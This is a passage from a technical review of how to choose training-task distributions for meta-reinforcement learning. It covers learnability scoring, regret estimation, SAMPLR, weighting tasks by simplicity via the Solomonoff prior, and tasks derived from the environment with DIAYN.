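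Rutherford and colleagues checked such estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate but did not correlate with how much the agent had left to learn. Positive value loss, another common estimate, did only a little better. The researchers suspect that the agent predicts its scores poorly because it sees so little of its surroundings. Jackson and colleagues had also found that value loss was a poor guide for choosing levels for a learned reinforcement-learning rule.

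Rutherford and colleagues instead score a level by its *learnability*,

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. Multiplying p by 1 − p combines the chance of a successful attempt to learn from with the room for improvement. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, plays thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before repeating the search.

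To test robustness, they sampled 10,000 new solvable levels and found the small percentage on which each agent did worst. They then ran the agent on those levels again, since some would have been among the worst only through bad luck. Sampling for Learnability beat random sampling and level replay on this test in single-agent JaxNav, Minigrid (a standard set of mazes) and XLand-Minigrid. XLand-Minigrid is the most relevant here because it is a meta-reinforcement-learning benchmark, where the agent has to work out each task's rules. In Minigrid, most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed test mazes, so that test alone would not have shown the difference.

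The problem in JaxNav was how regret was estimated. When the researchers computed regret from the true success rate and sampled only solvable levels, the results matched those of learnability. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it was highest on those levels.

Learnability also has limits. Rutherford and colleagues recommend it only where the outcome is success or failure and the environment is not random. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped maze succeeds half the time, so the maze would get the highest possible learnability however long the agent trained. Learnability also lacks the minimax guarantee. Even so, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted it because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*,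 try to improve the regret estimate instead. They agree that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and report that their own estimate, combined with a new level generator, consistently beats existing methods, especially in larger environments.

### When selection distorts the odds

Selecting levels changes how often things happen in training, and therefore the agent's prior. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show when this does harm. In one of their games, an agent eats either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in 30% and gives 10. Always eating the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple. If selection raises the apple's share of the training levels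 above 77%, the apple becomes the better choice in training but remains the worse one in use.

Level replay kept changing these shares during training and produced the worst agents of all the methods tested. Random sampling preserved the shares, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms. The best agents came from a method that used level replay to select the room layouts but chose the correct fruit at random.

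Distorted frequencies matter when something important stays hidden from the agent, such as black ice on a road. If the agent can find out which kind of level it is in, the evidence overrides the prior. A designer who samples roads at random keeps the frequencies right, but the agent gets little practice on icy roads. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, can select unusually icy roads without teaching the agent that ice is common. At each step, it uses the true frequency of ice and the agent's experience so far to sample where the ice might be. The agent then learns from what would have happened on that sampled road.

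The table shows average scores on simulated Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks.

| Training method | Realistic ice (about 6% of road) | 20% ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 581 | 332 | 95 | −76 |
| Level replay | 543 | 323 | 43 | −115 |
| Level replay, ice left to chance | 618 | 363 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 393 | 195 | −1 |

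SAMPLR did as well as the best alternative in realistic conditions and better on icier roads. Ordinary level replay scored worst throughout because, unexpectedly, it trained agents on less ice than random sampling did. This probably happened because scores, and with them the regret estimates, are higher on dry tracks.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and Jiang and colleagues used a perfect one. It also requires the true frequencies of whatever stays hidden from the agent, so a designer who knows nothing about those frequencies can't use it, and can't get them from minimax regret.

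### Weighting tasks by simplicity

A designer can also assume that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. The Solomonoff prior, mentioned earlier, makes this precise. Feed random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and treat the program that the bits happen to spell out as the task. The probability that the output starts with a sequence x is

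$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the machine, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum covers every program whose output starts with x. A 20-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 30-bit one.

The ideal predictor appeals to a designer who doesn't know the target tasks because its guarantee covers all computable ones. Over an endless sequence, the expected sum of the squared errors in its probabilities is at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that produced the sequence. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected sum is at most about 693, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

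In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to meta-train networks towards this ideal. The exact prior is impossible to compute because there are infinitely many programs, some never stop, and outputs can be endless. The team therefore generated a finite sample of random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and at most 256 output symbols. The networks learned to predict each symbol from those before it.

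Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better. Transformers trained on these outputs also did somewhat better than random guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to random sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. These results are encouraging, but random guessing is easy to beat. The experiments also didn't compare these networks with others trained on an equally large and varied set of tasks weighted differently, so they don't show that simplicity is a good way to weight tasks.

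Most short random programs are also dull. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the yield of interesting ones 137-fold by changing how they sampled programs. They prove that the prior stays universal under almost any such change, as long as every program keeps a nonzero probability, so universality gives a designer almost no help in choosing between sampling schemes. They also point out that a universal machine need not give much probability to the tasks people care about, while human-written text is already close to those tasks.

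### What a computable version loses

No predictor that can run on a real computer keeps the guarantee for all computable tasks. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by always adding the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.5.

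Few users will face a sequence built to defeat their predictor, so this weakens the claim that the method is universal more than it weakens the method itself. The choice of machine is a bigger practical problem. A pattern with a short description in one programming language may need a long one in another, and the theory treats all universal machines as equally good. Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of machine and limits. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Since a learner must have some assumptions, Sterkenburg recommends thinking hard about which ones it should have.

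*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) addresses the choice of machine by putting a prior over universal priors, so a system could learn which one suits its data. It describes this as the ideal form of meta-learning on data from universal machines, but it is just as incomputable as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a predictor loses if its training is slightly imperfect. Let w be the prior weight of a task and η the predictor's excess log loss in bits, averaged over the training distribution. The total squared error on that task is then at most about

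$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term is the error made while recognising the task, as in the earlier bound for an ideal predictor. The second comes from imperfect training and can be very large for rare tasks. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and a network predicts at random for the next 1,000 bits after it. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the average training loss, but it adds about 500 to the total squared error on a task that always starts with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern. Li and Teng prove that losses of this order are possible for infinitely many tasks. However, imperfect training adds at most 0.69η when the error is averaged over tasks weighted by their training frequencies.

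The same analysis suggests a remedy. If a designer reserves a share λ of training for an important family of tasks, the extra error on that family is at most on the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{\eta}{\lambda}$$

however little weight the original prior gave it. With a share of 5%, the second term is 20η, compared with a million times η for a family with a weight of one in a million. Li and Teng take this as support for mixing real-world data with data from random programs. The bound assumes that the network reaches the same η on the new mixture, which may be harder if the added tasks are difficult. It also leaves the designer to decide which families are important, and simplicity can't settle that.

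### Deriving tasks from the environment

Gupta and colleagues take the training tasks from the environment. They assume the designer has the robot and its surroundings but doesn't know what people will later ask the robot to do. Every future task then has the same physics and differs only in what earns a reward.

Their theory starts with tasks of reaching an unknown goal. The learner explores until it happens to end an episode at the goal, and from then on it returns there every time. If it ends an episode at state s with probability ρ(s), finding a goal there takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. If the goals have probabilities p(s), the average search takes

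$$\sum_s \frac{p(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

episodes. Suppose there are two possible goals, and the first is correct 90% of the time.

| How often the learner tries each goal | Average search, in episodes | Search if the goal is always the less favourable one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.0 | 2 |

When the designer knows the frequencies, the best strategy is to explore in proportion to their square roots, here three to one. Exploring in proportion to the frequencies themselves does no better on average than exploring evenly. When the designer doesn't know the frequencies, exploring evenly does best in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues prove that this holds in general for such tasks, and that meta-training on evenly distributed goals produces even exploration. They therefore also use minimax regret, with the environment's reachable states as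 the set of tasks.

Sampling states evenly is hard for a robot with many joints. Gupta and colleagues use an existing method, DIAYN, which gives an agent a random code. It trains the agent to visit states from which a second network, the discriminator, can recover the code. The agent therefore learns to visit different states for different codes. Each code then defines a task whose reward is high in states that the discriminator associates with that code. The researchers meta-train on these tasks with MAML.

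They tested the result on moving a point in a plane, making a two-legged simulated robot run at chosen speeds, and steering a four-legged one to chosen places. In all three, agents meta-trained on automatic tasks learned new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch. In the two easier environments, agents meta-trained on hand-designed tasks learned faster at first, but those meta-trained on automatic tasks soon caught up. With the four-legged robot, the agents meta-trained on hand-designed tasks stayed ahead. When the hand-designed tasks were a poor match for the test tasks, agents meta-trained on them often did worse than those meta-trained on automatic tasks.

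A discriminator with random weights also produced useful tasks for the point and the four-legged robot, although DIAYN's were generally better. Simply practising in the right environment evidently accounts for part of the benefit. Gaspard's random games, described earlier, generate the environment's dynamics at random as well.

The proof covers only environments without randomness and learners that don't adjust their search based on what they find before reaching the goal. A more practical objection is that people have no interest in reaching most states. A four-legged robot can fall over in many ways, so if its training tasks are spread evenly over its states, much of its training will be on falling over.

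### What a principled design must state

The principles differ mainly in what they assume about the target tasks. Let Q be the set of target distributions that the designer considers possible, c(T) the cost per unit of regret on task T, and R<sub>T</sub>(p, B) the system's regret on T after meta-training on the distribution p with a compute budget B. A general form of the design problem is

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{q\in Q}\;\sum_T q(T)\,c(T)\,R_T(p,B)$$

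If Q contains a single distribution, the designer minimises the average cost under that distribution. Simplicity weighting is an example, where Q contains only the Solomonoff prior or an approximation to it. If Q contains every distribution over a set of tasks and all costs are equal, the formula becomes minimax regret. Nobody can solve the formula exactly for a realistic system, but it shows what a designer has to specify.

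The *target set* comes first, because no selection method can find a level that its generator can't produce. Designers often know something about how frequent the possible tasks will be, but not their exact frequencies, and Q can express this. In the example with systems A and B, suppose that between 80% and 100% of levels will be of the first kind and the rest of the second. A's worst average regret over that range is 1.6 and B's is 3, so A is the better choice, although minimax regret over all mixtures favoured B.

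The *severity of failure* on each part of the target set can reverse this decision. If a point of regret on the second kind of level counts five times as much as one on the first, A's worst average weighted regret over the same range rises to 4.8, while B's is 3.4. A designer who doesn't set these weights explicitly still sets them through the scale of each task's rewards. In the lever game, rewards ten times as large drew nearly all the training to levels with nothing to learn.

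A *compute budget* matters because the best task distribution for unlimited training may be poor for a short run, as when MAML failed in four of five runs on the full range of target goals. Choosing tasks also takes computation. Robust level replay used twice as many environment interactions as the ordinary version, and it was 80% slower than Sampling for Learnability in single-agent JaxNav. Rutherford and colleagues gave their own method fewer training updates in two environments to compensate for its search. Without such a correction, a selection method may look better only because it used more computation.

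The last requirement is a *test on tasks that played no part in the design*. Testing on new levels from the training generator shows whether the system has memorised its training levels, but not whether the generator left something out. Jiang and colleagues' Formula 1 tracks are a better test because they were longer, more complex and often icier than typical training tracks, but the researchers still chose both the training conditions and the test. People outside the project could supply the test tasks once the design is final. Any task that the generator could never have produced would reveal a gap in the target set.
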